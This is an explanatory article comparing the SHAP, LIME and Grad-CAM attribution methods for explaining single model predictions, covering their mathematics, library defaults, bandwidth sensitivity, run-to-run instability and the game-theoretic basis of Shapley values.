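# SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM compared: what each attribution method measures

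## What a feature attribution is, and the question each method asks

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM each explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each method takes a trained model and one input (a photograph, a paragraph, a row of a table) and produces an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Each scored part, called a unit, may be a table column, a word, a patch of an image or a cell in one of the network's internal grids.

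Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* in February 2016. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues followed in October 2016 with *Grad-CAM* (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), a method for image networks. In May 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which lists LIME as one of six earlier methods that share the same mathematical form.

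### The classifier as a function

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and returns one number for each class. For a bank's classifier, the input might be an applicant's income and debts; for an image classifier, it is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. All three methods explain the trained function without changing its weights.

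A neural network usually reaches its output in two stages. Its last layer computes a class score for each class, also known as a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities. With three classes and class scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5.

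The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (3, 2), the gradient is (2, 3). Software computes the output in a forward pass through the network's layers and the gradient in a backward pass from the output towards the input. Slopes only describe the effect of small changes. In what researchers call saturation, a feature raises a class score up to some ceiling and the input already lies well above that ceiling, so the gradient is zero even though deleting the feature would lower the score.

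Class score and probability can have very different gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe an input that raises every class score at the same rate. The class score has a steep slope in that input, but the probability doesn't change. Two networks can also return identical probabilities around an input and have different class-score gradients, if one of them adds the same input-dependent amount to all its class scores. Lerma and Lucas therefore generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM because of saturation, where the gradient of the probability becomes very small on confident predictions. The slope of a probability p in its own class score is p(1 − p), which is 0.22 at p = 0.67 and only 0.01 at p = 0.99.

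The original papers differ on which model output to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from the gradient of the class score, Ribeiro and colleagues define the output LIME explains as a probability, and SHAP explains whichever output the user picks. Lerma and Lucas also found Grad-CAM code that used probabilities instead of class scores. Comparing a LIME explanation of a probability with a Grad-CAM map of a class score therefore changes both the method and the output being explained.

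Grad-CAM also depends on the structure of convolutional networks, which are neural networks used mainly for images. A convolutional layer has many filters, each a grid of perhaps three by three weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them at every position, and adds up the products. The network usually sets negative sums to zero, and the resulting grid of activations is called a feature map. Its values are high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and a filter deep in the network may respond to something specific, such as a dog's ear.

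Feature maps get coarser through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues give the maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG, a standard image network, as 14 by 14 cells. The maps still keep the layout of the picture, so the top-left cell corresponds to the top-left of the photograph. In networks such as VGG, fully connected layers then combine all positions to compute the class scores, which removes the layout.

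### Attribution, global importance and causal effect

Attributions are easiest to understand in a linear model, which is where *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) begins. Suppose a bank scores applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debts, with both in tens of thousands of dollars. The coefficients 2 and −3 describe the model as a whole. For one applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 4, a natural attribution multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value, which gives +10 for income and −12 for debts.

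Chen and colleagues point out that that multiplication implicitly compares the applicant with one whose income and debts are both zero. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 4 and debts of 1. Compared with that average, the same person gets +2 for income and −9 for debts. Both calculations are correct, but the first pair adds up to −2, the gap between this applicant's result and the zero applicant's, while the second adds up to −7, the gap to the average applicant's result of 5. An attribution thus always involves a reference, the value or distribution that stands in for a unit treated as absent, and the three methods handle it differently.

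The example also shows how local attribution differs from global importance. Measured from the average, another applicant with debts of exactly 1 would receive a score of zero for debts, even though debts have the larger coefficient in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that, in models generally, features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. A bank that must explain a decision to one rejected applicant therefore needs the local score.

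Analysts often build a global ranking from local attributions by computing them for every row of a dataset and averaging their absolute values. Averaging signed scores would not work. In the bank's model, for example, contributions measured from the average sum to zero over the whole dataset. Other global measures divide up a different quantity. SAGE, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats as a relative of SHAP, divides the model's predictive performance over the whole dataset among the features, whereas a local method divides a single output.

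An attribution describes the model, and people are more likely to go wrong by reading it as causal advice about the world. SHAP's documentation includes a warning against this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so that they knew the true causes of renewal, and trained a tree-based model on eight features. The three most important features by SHAP were the discount, advertising spend and the number of bugs a customer had reported.

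The SHAP scores for bug reports, discounts and advertising would all have misled a manager about what affects renewal. Customers who reported more bugs got higher SHAP scores for renewal, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect and running into one had a negative effect. The scores were higher because of a hidden variable, the customer's need for the product. Customers who needed it more used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often. Discounts had negative scores despite a small positive effect, because the simulated sales staff gave them to customers who were likely to leave. Advertising had positive scores but no effect. This error did not come from a hidden variable. The model relied on advertising spend because it carried information about two real causes, monthly usage and the date of the last upgrade. SHAP did recover the direction of one true effect, the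 regional economy's, which was independent of the other features and of the hidden variables.

SHAP importance can also understate or overstate a feature's causal effect. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in five small simulated systems. In one, a first variable affects the outcome only through a second, and the model sees both. The first variable gets a low SHAP importance because the second already carries its information, yet changing the first would have a large effect on the outcome. In another system, the feature is a consequence of the outcome. It gets a high importance because it predicts the outcome well, but changing it would have no effect on the outcome.

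The SHAP scores can still be right about the model. Chen and colleagues observe that one common version of SHAP has a causal reading, as an intervention on the model's inputs. For example, entering a smaller figure in the debts column changes the bank's score. But finding out whether paying off debts would make the applicant less likely to default takes an experiment or assumptions about how the data came about.

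### Three questions about one prediction

For SHAP, the question is how to divide the gap between the model's average output and its output for this input among the units. Lundberg and Lee call the average output the base value. If a renewal model returns 0.60 on average and 0.85 for one customer, SHAP divides the difference of 0.25 among that customer's features. Some features may get negative scores, but the scores must sum to 0.25. SHAP calculates each feature's score by averaging how much the output changes when that feature is added to different groups of the other features.

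LIME asks which simple linear model best imitates the original model on perturbed copies of a given input. It deletes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the original model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input, and uses the coefficients as the scores. LIME produces scores even when the linear model fits badly. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they propose showing the user how well the linear model fits.

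The question for Grad-CAM is where an image activates the feature maps that raise a given class score. The method uses gradients to weight each feature map by its influence on the score, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The output is a coarse heat map for that class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a map over the cat for the class "tiger cat" and over the dog for "boxer". The values in a map do not generally add up to the class score or to a difference between two outputs, so a cell's value of 0.4 is not comparable to a SHAP value of 0.4.

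Two methods can rank the parts of the same photograph differently without either being miscalculated, because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey go further and say it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. That is fair when each method has answered its own question well, but it doesn't excuse a LIME fit that misses the model's behaviour or a SHAP estimate from too few samples.

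### Access to the model and suitable data

LIME requires only that the user can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. A hospital that rents a diagnostic model through a web service can use LIME without seeing the model's weights. Grad-CAM requires the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer and the gradient of the class score with respect to them, so the user must have the network itself.

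SHAP is the name of a family of estimators, so it fits neither description. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for attributions based on Shapley values, the game-theory averages that underlie SHAP. Some work on any model but introduce random sampling error. Others use the structure of one type of model and run much faster. The current *API Reference* for the SHAP software lists both kinds. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, another attribution library, marks which methods need a backward pass.

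| Method | What the user needs from the model | Type of model | Usual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | Any classifier or regressor | Tables, text, images |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Any | Tables, text, images |
| TreeSHAP | The structure of the trees | Tree ensembles | Tables |
| DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP | Internal computations and gradients | Neural networks | Images, other numerical inputs |
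| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | Convolutional networks | Images |

Published "SHAP explanations" may therefore come from quite different procedures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks that diagnose malaria from images, introduces SHAP as an average over all feature subsets but computes a gradient-based approximation. The study therefore did not treat its networks as black boxes.

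There are so many estimators mainly because exact Shapley values take so much computation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) notes that the number of forward passes they need grows as 2 to the power of the number of features. For a table with 30 columns, that is more than a billion passes. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, however many pixels the image has. LIME's running time depends on how many perturbed copies it runs and how slow the model is. On 2016 hardware, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

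Most direct comparisons use images because they are the only kind of data well suited to all three methods. For tables, the choice is normally between SHAP and LIME, since table columns have no spatial layout for a heat map to show. Grad-CAM also works beyond classification, because its target can be any output with a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to words in image captions and to answers to questions about a picture.

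Chatbots and other generative language models fit this framework less well. SHAP's software includes wrappers for text generation, but the meaning of the resulting scores is less clear than for a classifier. A generative model produces text piece by piece, and the words it has already written become part of the input for the next one. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a resulting error, the "self-attribution fallacy", in which a reader takes high scores on words the model has just written as evidence about which part of the prompt mattered.

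## LIME: fitting a simple model to perturbed copies of the input

LIME fits a linear model to perturbed copies of an input. This model, called a surrogate, approximates the original model near that input. Its coefficients depend on how the software perturbs the input and weights each copy.

### The steps for an image

Suppose an image network labels a photograph "lion" with a probability of 0.80. To explain this prediction, the open-source LIME library first divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default algorithm, quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together. Quickshift produced about 60 superpixels on average in the paper's test photographs.

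The library then prepares a reference for each superpixel, by default a flat patch in the superpixel's average colour. To make a perturbed copy, it goes through the superpixels and independently replaces each one with its reference with 50% probability. It records the result as a row of ones (kept) and zeros (replaced), so (1, 0, 1, 1, …) describes a copy with the second superpixel replaced. The original photograph is represented by a row of ones.

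By default the library makes 1,000 copies, runs the network on each and records the probability of "lion". The probability might be 0.7 on a copy that shows the lion's face and 0.1 on a copy that hides it. A function called the kernel weights each copy by how closely it resembles the original. A weighted linear regression then predicts the probabilities from the ones and zeros. A coefficient of 0.3 for a superpixel means that, in the surrogate, showing that superpixel instead of its flat patch raises the probability of "lion" by 0.3.

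Finally, the library by default highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. It doesn't show the sizes of the coefficients or the superpixels that count against the class. The minimum weight for display is zero, so the library highlights five superpixels with coefficients near 0.003 the same way as five with coefficients near 0.3.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the method as a search for the best surrogate:

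ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the model's output for the class in question. G is the set of candidate surrogates and g is one candidate. "Why Should I Trust You?" uses linear models and mentions decision trees and rule lists as alternatives. The loss L measures how poorly g approximates f near x, the kernel πₓ defines "near", and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the candidate that minimizes the loss plus the penalty.

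The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each copy appears in this formula in two forms. The altered image, z, goes into the network, and its row of ones and zeros, z′, goes into the surrogate. A linear surrogate computes g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, usually with a constant added, and the weight wⱼ is the score of unit j.

The kernel is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance between the copy and the original and σ is the bandwidth. A smaller σ makes the weight fall faster as D increases. The LIME library divides by 2σ² instead of σ².

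In the 2016 paper, Ω(g) is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other, which limits the explanation to K units. Finding the best set of K units exactly would take too much computation, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty loosens, units enter the regression one after another. The procedure picks K units this way, then refits their weights by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

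### The 2016 paper and the library

The library departs from the paper at almost every step for images.

| Step | 2016 paper, images | Library, images | Library, tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Superpixel, from any standard algorithm | Superpixel, from quickshift | Column, cut into four bins |
| Reference | Grey | The superpixel's mean colour | A value from a randomly chosen bin |
| Units kept in a copy | A number drawn uniformly, then that many units | Each unit with probability 1/2 | Each column lands in the original bin with probability 1/4 |
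| Distance | L2 (straight-line) | Cosine | Euclidean (straight-line) |
| Bandwidth | σ, a free setting | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Copies | N, a free setting | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Regression | Lasso picks K units, then least squares | Ridge | Ridge |

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them all a little but rarely sets any to zero. The library's image explanation therefore gives every superpixel a score, and the display highlights the top five. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that with 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels, the default penalty has little effect.

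The sampling rule matters more, because the library almost never gives the network a nearly intact photograph. If each of 60 superpixels has an even chance of being kept, about 95% of copies keep between 23 and 37, and fewer than one in ten million keep 50 or more. Under the paper's rule, nearly one in five would keep that many.

The default kernel does little to correct this. The cosine distance between a copy and the original is 1 − √(share of superpixels kept), so the weight depends only on how many superpixels remain. At a bandwidth of 0.25, a copy that keeps three quarters of its superpixels has a weight of 0.87, one that keeps half has 0.50 and one that keeps a quarter has 0.14. Typical copies keep about half, and their weights range only from about 0.3 to 0.7. An explanation from the library therefore mostly describes how the network responds to half-covered photographs, although "local"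 suggests small changes to the original.

Other software uses different settings. Xplique, a library of attribution methods, defaults to 150 copies, Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 45. DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps the original library but makes 5,000 copies and sets the bandwidth to 25. The original library's cosine distance never exceeds 1, so at that bandwidth every copy has a weight above 0.999 and the kernel has almost no effect. Researchers who report only that they "used LIME" have not given enough information for others to reproduce their explanation.

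### Words and table columns

For text, the unit is a distinct word, and switching it off deletes every occurrence. The kernel again uses cosine distance, but Garreau and Mardaoui note that the sampling differs from that for images. The library's text version first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks that many words at random. It makes 5,000 copies by default. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to compare two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had higher accuracy on validation data but was much worse, which they say was easy to see from the words LIME highlighted.

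Tables need an extra step, because a number such as a debt of 40,000 dollars has no obvious "off" state. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain that the library splits each column at the quartiles of a training set, giving four bins that each hold a quarter of the rows. For each perturbed copy, it picks a bin at random in each column and draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training data there. The surrogate's input for each column is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the original row's value and 0 otherwise.

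Each resulting score applies to a range of values. For a model of Boston house prices, Garreau and von Luxburg show an explanation in which a low share of lower-status residents counts towards a higher price. A reader may find "debts above 20,000 dollars" easier to use than "debts", but two applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different outputs. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a regression model trained on a wine dataset, where explanations for different wines from the same bins were indistinguishable. Two applicants with similar values may also get very different explanations if a bin boundary separates them.

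The number of bins can also erase a feature. If the model is linear, the score of a column tends towards

score = λ × (mean of its own bin − average of the other bins' means),

where λ is the model's coefficient for that column. Suppose a column's values spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the row has a value of 1. With four bins, the row falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The other three means average −0.83, so the score is 3.33 × λ. With five bins, the row falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. Its mean is 0, the others also average 0, and the score is zero however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten columns, and all ten scores fell to nearly zero when they changed four bins to five.

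### What the scores converge to

The coefficients are random because the copies are. Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images that the coefficients settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, as long as the model's output is bounded. Garreau and von Luxburg proved the same for tabular data. The limit depends only on the model, the input and the settings, so it is what LIME estimates.

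The proofs are less useful for deciding how many copies to use. For images, the number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/σ²). At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor for small bandwidths or many superpixels. The coefficients may stabilize with far fewer copies, but the theorem does not guarantee that 1,000 are enough.

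The limit is linear in the model, which makes the scores easier to interpret. If a model's output is the sum of two parts, its explanation is the sum of the parts' explanations. The explanation for a forest that averages 1,000 decision trees is therefore the average of the trees' explanations.

For an image model that is itself linear, the limit has a simple formula. The score of superpixel j is

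wⱼ = Σ λᵤ × (xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in the superpixel,

where λᵤ is the model's weight for the pixel, xᵤ is the pixel's value and rᵤ is its value in the reference. This is the calculation from the bank example, with the reference image in place of the average applicant, and the bandwidth has no influence on it. Garreau and Mardaoui checked it on a handwritten digit with a black reference, and five runs of LIME matched the formula. One superpixel lay where the model's weights were high but contained only black pixels, and it received a score of zero.

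The formula also shows a weakness of the library's default reference, which is the superpixel's own mean colour. Suppose a superpixel has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model adds them up. The superpixel scores 2.0 against a black reference but zero against its mean of 0.5, because the differences (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) cancel out. LIME's default therefore can't detect a model's response to the average brightness of a patch, since the flat replacement has the same average.

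Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the limit for a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. They used a black reference, so covering any part of the shape switches the detector off. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a score of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the bandwidth is large, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), even one that contains only a sliver of the shape. Two superpixels get about 0.5 each, but four get about 0.125 each, which adds up to only half of the detector's output. LIME doesn't require scores to sum to the prediction, so the total can depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall.

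The linear formula also captures part of what LIME does with deep networks, which are not linear. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the fixed weights λᵤ with the network's gradients, averaged along a straight path from the reference image to the photograph. Multiplying these averages by the change in each pixel gives integrated gradients, another attribution method. The researchers compared the top five superpixels from each method using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists.

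On small images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with twelve layers. On full-size photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. An index of 0.35 corresponds to between two and three shared superpixels out of five. The link requires a smooth model, so it fails completely for decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

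### Causes that a linear surrogate cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. The first is that its units, which are superpixels for images, cannot represent some of the features a model uses. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone runs through the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express it. LIME would still score each superpixel, and a reader might conclude that the model had recognised some old-fashioned object.

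The second limit is non-linearity close to the input. An extreme case is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise. Over the four possible copies, with equal weights, the best linear fit is a constant 0.5, so both patches score zero even though the output depends only on them. With each explanation, the library returns R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Here R² would be zero, which would reveal the problem. It would be a less reliable warning for the sepia model, since a surrogate may reproduce the effect of greying out patches quite well without expressing the reason for it.

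### Sensitivity to the bandwidth

For a non-linear model, the bandwidth can even change the sign of a score. Suppose a network outputs 0.1 with patches A and B both hidden, 0.7 with only A visible, 0.8 with only B visible, and 0.6 with both visible, as in the original image. With a very narrow bandwidth and no penalty, the regression depends almost entirely on the original and the copies with one patch missing. Patch A then scores −0.2, because adding it to B lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.6. With a very wide bandwidth, all four copies count equally, and A scores +0.2, the average of −0.2 and the 0.6 gain from adding A when B is hidden. This equal-weight average is A's Banzhaf value, a quantity from game theory.

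Garreau and von Luxburg found the same reversal on real data. They explained one prediction of the wine model at a range of bandwidths, with 1,000 copies per run and 100 runs at each bandwidth. As the bandwidth grew, the score of one of the first four features changed sign, so the choice of bandwidth determined whether that feature appeared to raise or lower the prediction. All scores shrank to zero at very small bandwidths and settled at stable values at large ones.

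Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) contains a stronger warning, that a bad choice of bandwidth can remove an important feature even from the explanation of a linear model. That analysis used a kernel based on the distance between the actual values in two rows. Their later paper studied the library's own kernel, which counts how many columns fall outside the original bins. With that kernel, the bandwidth has no effect on the scores of a linear model.

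They recommend a large bandwidth for tables and consider the library's default satisfactory. A bandwidth that large makes the explanation hardly local. With the bandwidth given in the library's documentation, a copy that differs from the original in every column still has a weight of 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75 × number of columns), which is slightly wider and raises that minimum weight to 0.51.

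### Run-to-run instability

Running LIME twice on the same input can give two different explanations, because each run draws new perturbed copies. *Green LIME* (2025), which applies statistical experimental design to LIME, calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel weights the copies.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured the instability and attributed it to those same weights. They explained the ResNet18 network's predictions for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using ten random seeds for each. They kept the superpixels fixed so that only the sampling varied. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from two runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, or roughly 11 shared superpixels out of 20, even with more than 2,000 copies.

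This happens because the weights become very small. By their formula, a copy with one superpixel hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half of 20 superpixels hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. When coin tosses decide which of the 20 to hide, only about 2 in 100,000 copies have at most one hidden. Almost every copy therefore has almost no effect on the fit, the ridge penalty outweighs the data, and the coefficients end up close to zero in an order that depends on chance. Their experiments support this explanation, since LIME became clearly more stable at small bandwidths when they removed the weighting and slightly more stable when they removed the penalty.

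However, these figures do not apply to the library's default settings. Tan and colleagues used L2 distance, as the 2016 paper did, but combined it with the library's bandwidth of 0.25, which is meant for cosine distance by default. Hiding one superpixel already gives an L2 distance of 1, the largest value cosine distance can take. With the library's defaults, a half-covered copy keeps a weight of 0.50, so vanishing weights cannot be the main source of instability there.

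*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports much better agreement. It generated ten explanations for each of 100 images, again with fixed superpixels, and used Kendall's W to measure how well the superpixel rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Standard LIME averaged 0.889. Two variants that fill the hidden regions by inpainting, LILI and LIME-G, averaged 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic copies did not make the rankings more consistent. This test ranked only the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, which are the easiest to rank consistently, so the 0.889 is not directly comparable with the Jaccard index of 0.4.

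All of these tests probably understate the variation an ordinary user sees. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) likewise defines consistency as the average rank correlation between runs with the same segmentation. Unless the user sets quickshift's own random seed, the library picks a new one for each explanation, so two runs may differ in their superpixels as well as their scores.

### GLIME and other remedies

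The simplest remedy is to fix the random seeds. This makes the explanation the same every time, but no closer to the limit than one from any other single run. Drawing more copies brings it closer but takes more computing time.

Tan and colleagues instead changed the sampling. Their framework, GLIME, draws copies near the input more often rather than giving them more weight. In one version, GLIME-Binomial, each superpixel stays visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and all copies count equally. They prove that it converges to the same limit as LIME with their kernel and needs far fewer copies to do so. The table gives the average Jaccard index of the top 20 superpixels across seeds and the share of superpixels that the formula hides.

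| Bandwidth | Share hidden by GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Binomial, 128 copies | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 copies | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row may mean very little. With 60 superpixels and 1,024 copies, the formula would probably not hide any superpixels in the whole run. Every copy would then be the original photograph, and runs can easily agree when the regression has no variation to fit. At bandwidths where GLIME-Binomial hides a useful share of the image, agreement between runs with 1,024 copies is between 0.66 and 0.77. This is better than 0.4, but several of the 20 superpixels still depend on chance.

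GLIME-Gauss is steadier at every bandwidth above 0.25. It adds random noise to the photograph without hiding any of it, so it needs no reference. However, its scores measure the effect of small changes to the photograph, much as a gradient does, whereas LIME's scores measure the effect of covering parts of it. The two sets of scores can differ widely when the network's output has saturated.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. When the network's prediction was right, participants rated how well an explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. When the prediction was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against 2.33 for LIME. The groups were small, and an explanation can match people's intuition without being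 faithful to the network.

Many other variants change a single step, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts them by that step. MPS-LIME, for instance, links neighbouring superpixels in a graph and samples connected groups of them. Another variant replaces ridge regression with Bayesian regression, so that prior knowledge about the scores can stabilise the estimate. For text, AttentionLIME uses the model's attention weights to narrow down which words to sample and so, unlike LIME, needs access to the model's internals.

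Some variants, such as DLIME, take their samples from real data. DLIME groups the training rows into clusters and fits the surrogate to the cluster nearest the input, which removes the randomness. Tan and colleagues object that the rows in that cluster may not give a good local approximation. S-LIME keeps the random copies and uses a hypothesis test to decide when it has drawn enough for a stable explanation. This addresses the sampling error directly, but Tan and colleagues note that it takes substantially more computing time.

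## SHAP: averaging a feature's contribution over coalitions

With LIME, the user chooses how to weight the perturbed copies, and that choice can change the sign of a score. SHAP takes its weights from cooperative game theory, the study of how players might divide what they earn together. In SHAP, the players are the units of the input, and the amount to be divided is the difference between the model's output for this input and its base value.

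### From orders to the Shapley value

A coalition S is a set of units treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. A value function v gives an output v(S) for every coalition. With M units there are 2^M coalitions, from the empty coalition ∅ to the full coalition N. When unit i joins a coalition S, the output changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the unit's marginal contribution to S.

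Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score based on two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, 5 for a patient with only one, and 2 for a patient with both. Suppose a patient has both, and a symptom left out of the coalition is treated as one the patient doesn't have. If fever joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, and cough then lowers it from 5 to 2, so fever contributes 5 and cough −3. If cough joins first, the two contributions swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a contribution of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and these add up to the patient's score of 2.

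A unit's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the units can join. Many orders place the same units before unit i, so the average simplifies to a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of units in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those units come before i. The theorem in Lundberg and Lee's paper misprints this formula by pairing these weights with a sum over coalitions that already include i. For the full coalition, the weight would then contain the factorial of −1, which is undefined.

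With three units, the Shapley value of one unit gives a weight of 1/3 to its contribution when neither of the other two is present, 1/3 when both are, and 1/6 to each of the two cases where only one is. The Banzhaf value, which LIME approaches at a very wide bandwidth, weights all four cases at 1/4. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least two of three patches are visible and 0 otherwise. Adding a patch changes the output only when exactly one other patch is visible, so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Summed over the three patches, the Shapley values equal the output of 1, but the Banzhaf values come to 1.5.

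### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value φ₀ plus all the scores equals the model's output for the input. Missingness means that a unit already missing from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a unit's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be at least as large in that model too.

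Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) illustrate consistency with two small decision trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. The first outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. The second adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more in it. An older method by Saabas follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. With equal numbers of patients in each leaf, cough gets 40 in the first tree but only 25 in the second, because the second tree splits on cough first. SHAP gives cough 30 in the first tree and 35 in the second.

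According to the theorem, only the Shapley value has all three properties. The proof relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry, meaning that two units with equal marginal contributions to every coalition must get equal scores. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as an assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but dropped it as redundant a year later. Taken literally, the three remaining properties allow other attributions. For example, only symmetry excludes a rule that always adds fever before cough, whatever the model. This rule gives 5 and −3 for the sickness score. Those scores add up to 2, and each is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when the unit's contributions rise.

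The theorem also takes the value function as given, and a different value function can reverse the signs of the Shapley values. In the sickness example, leaving a symptom out of the coalition could instead mean that the doctor hasn't checked for it. Suppose each symptom occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. The average score is then 3, the average for patients known to have a fever is 3.5, and the score with both symptoms is still 2. Fever contributes +0.5 if it joins first and −1.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −0.5, as is cough's. The earlier values of +1 explained why this patient scores higher than a healthy person, while these explain why the patient scores lower than the average patient.

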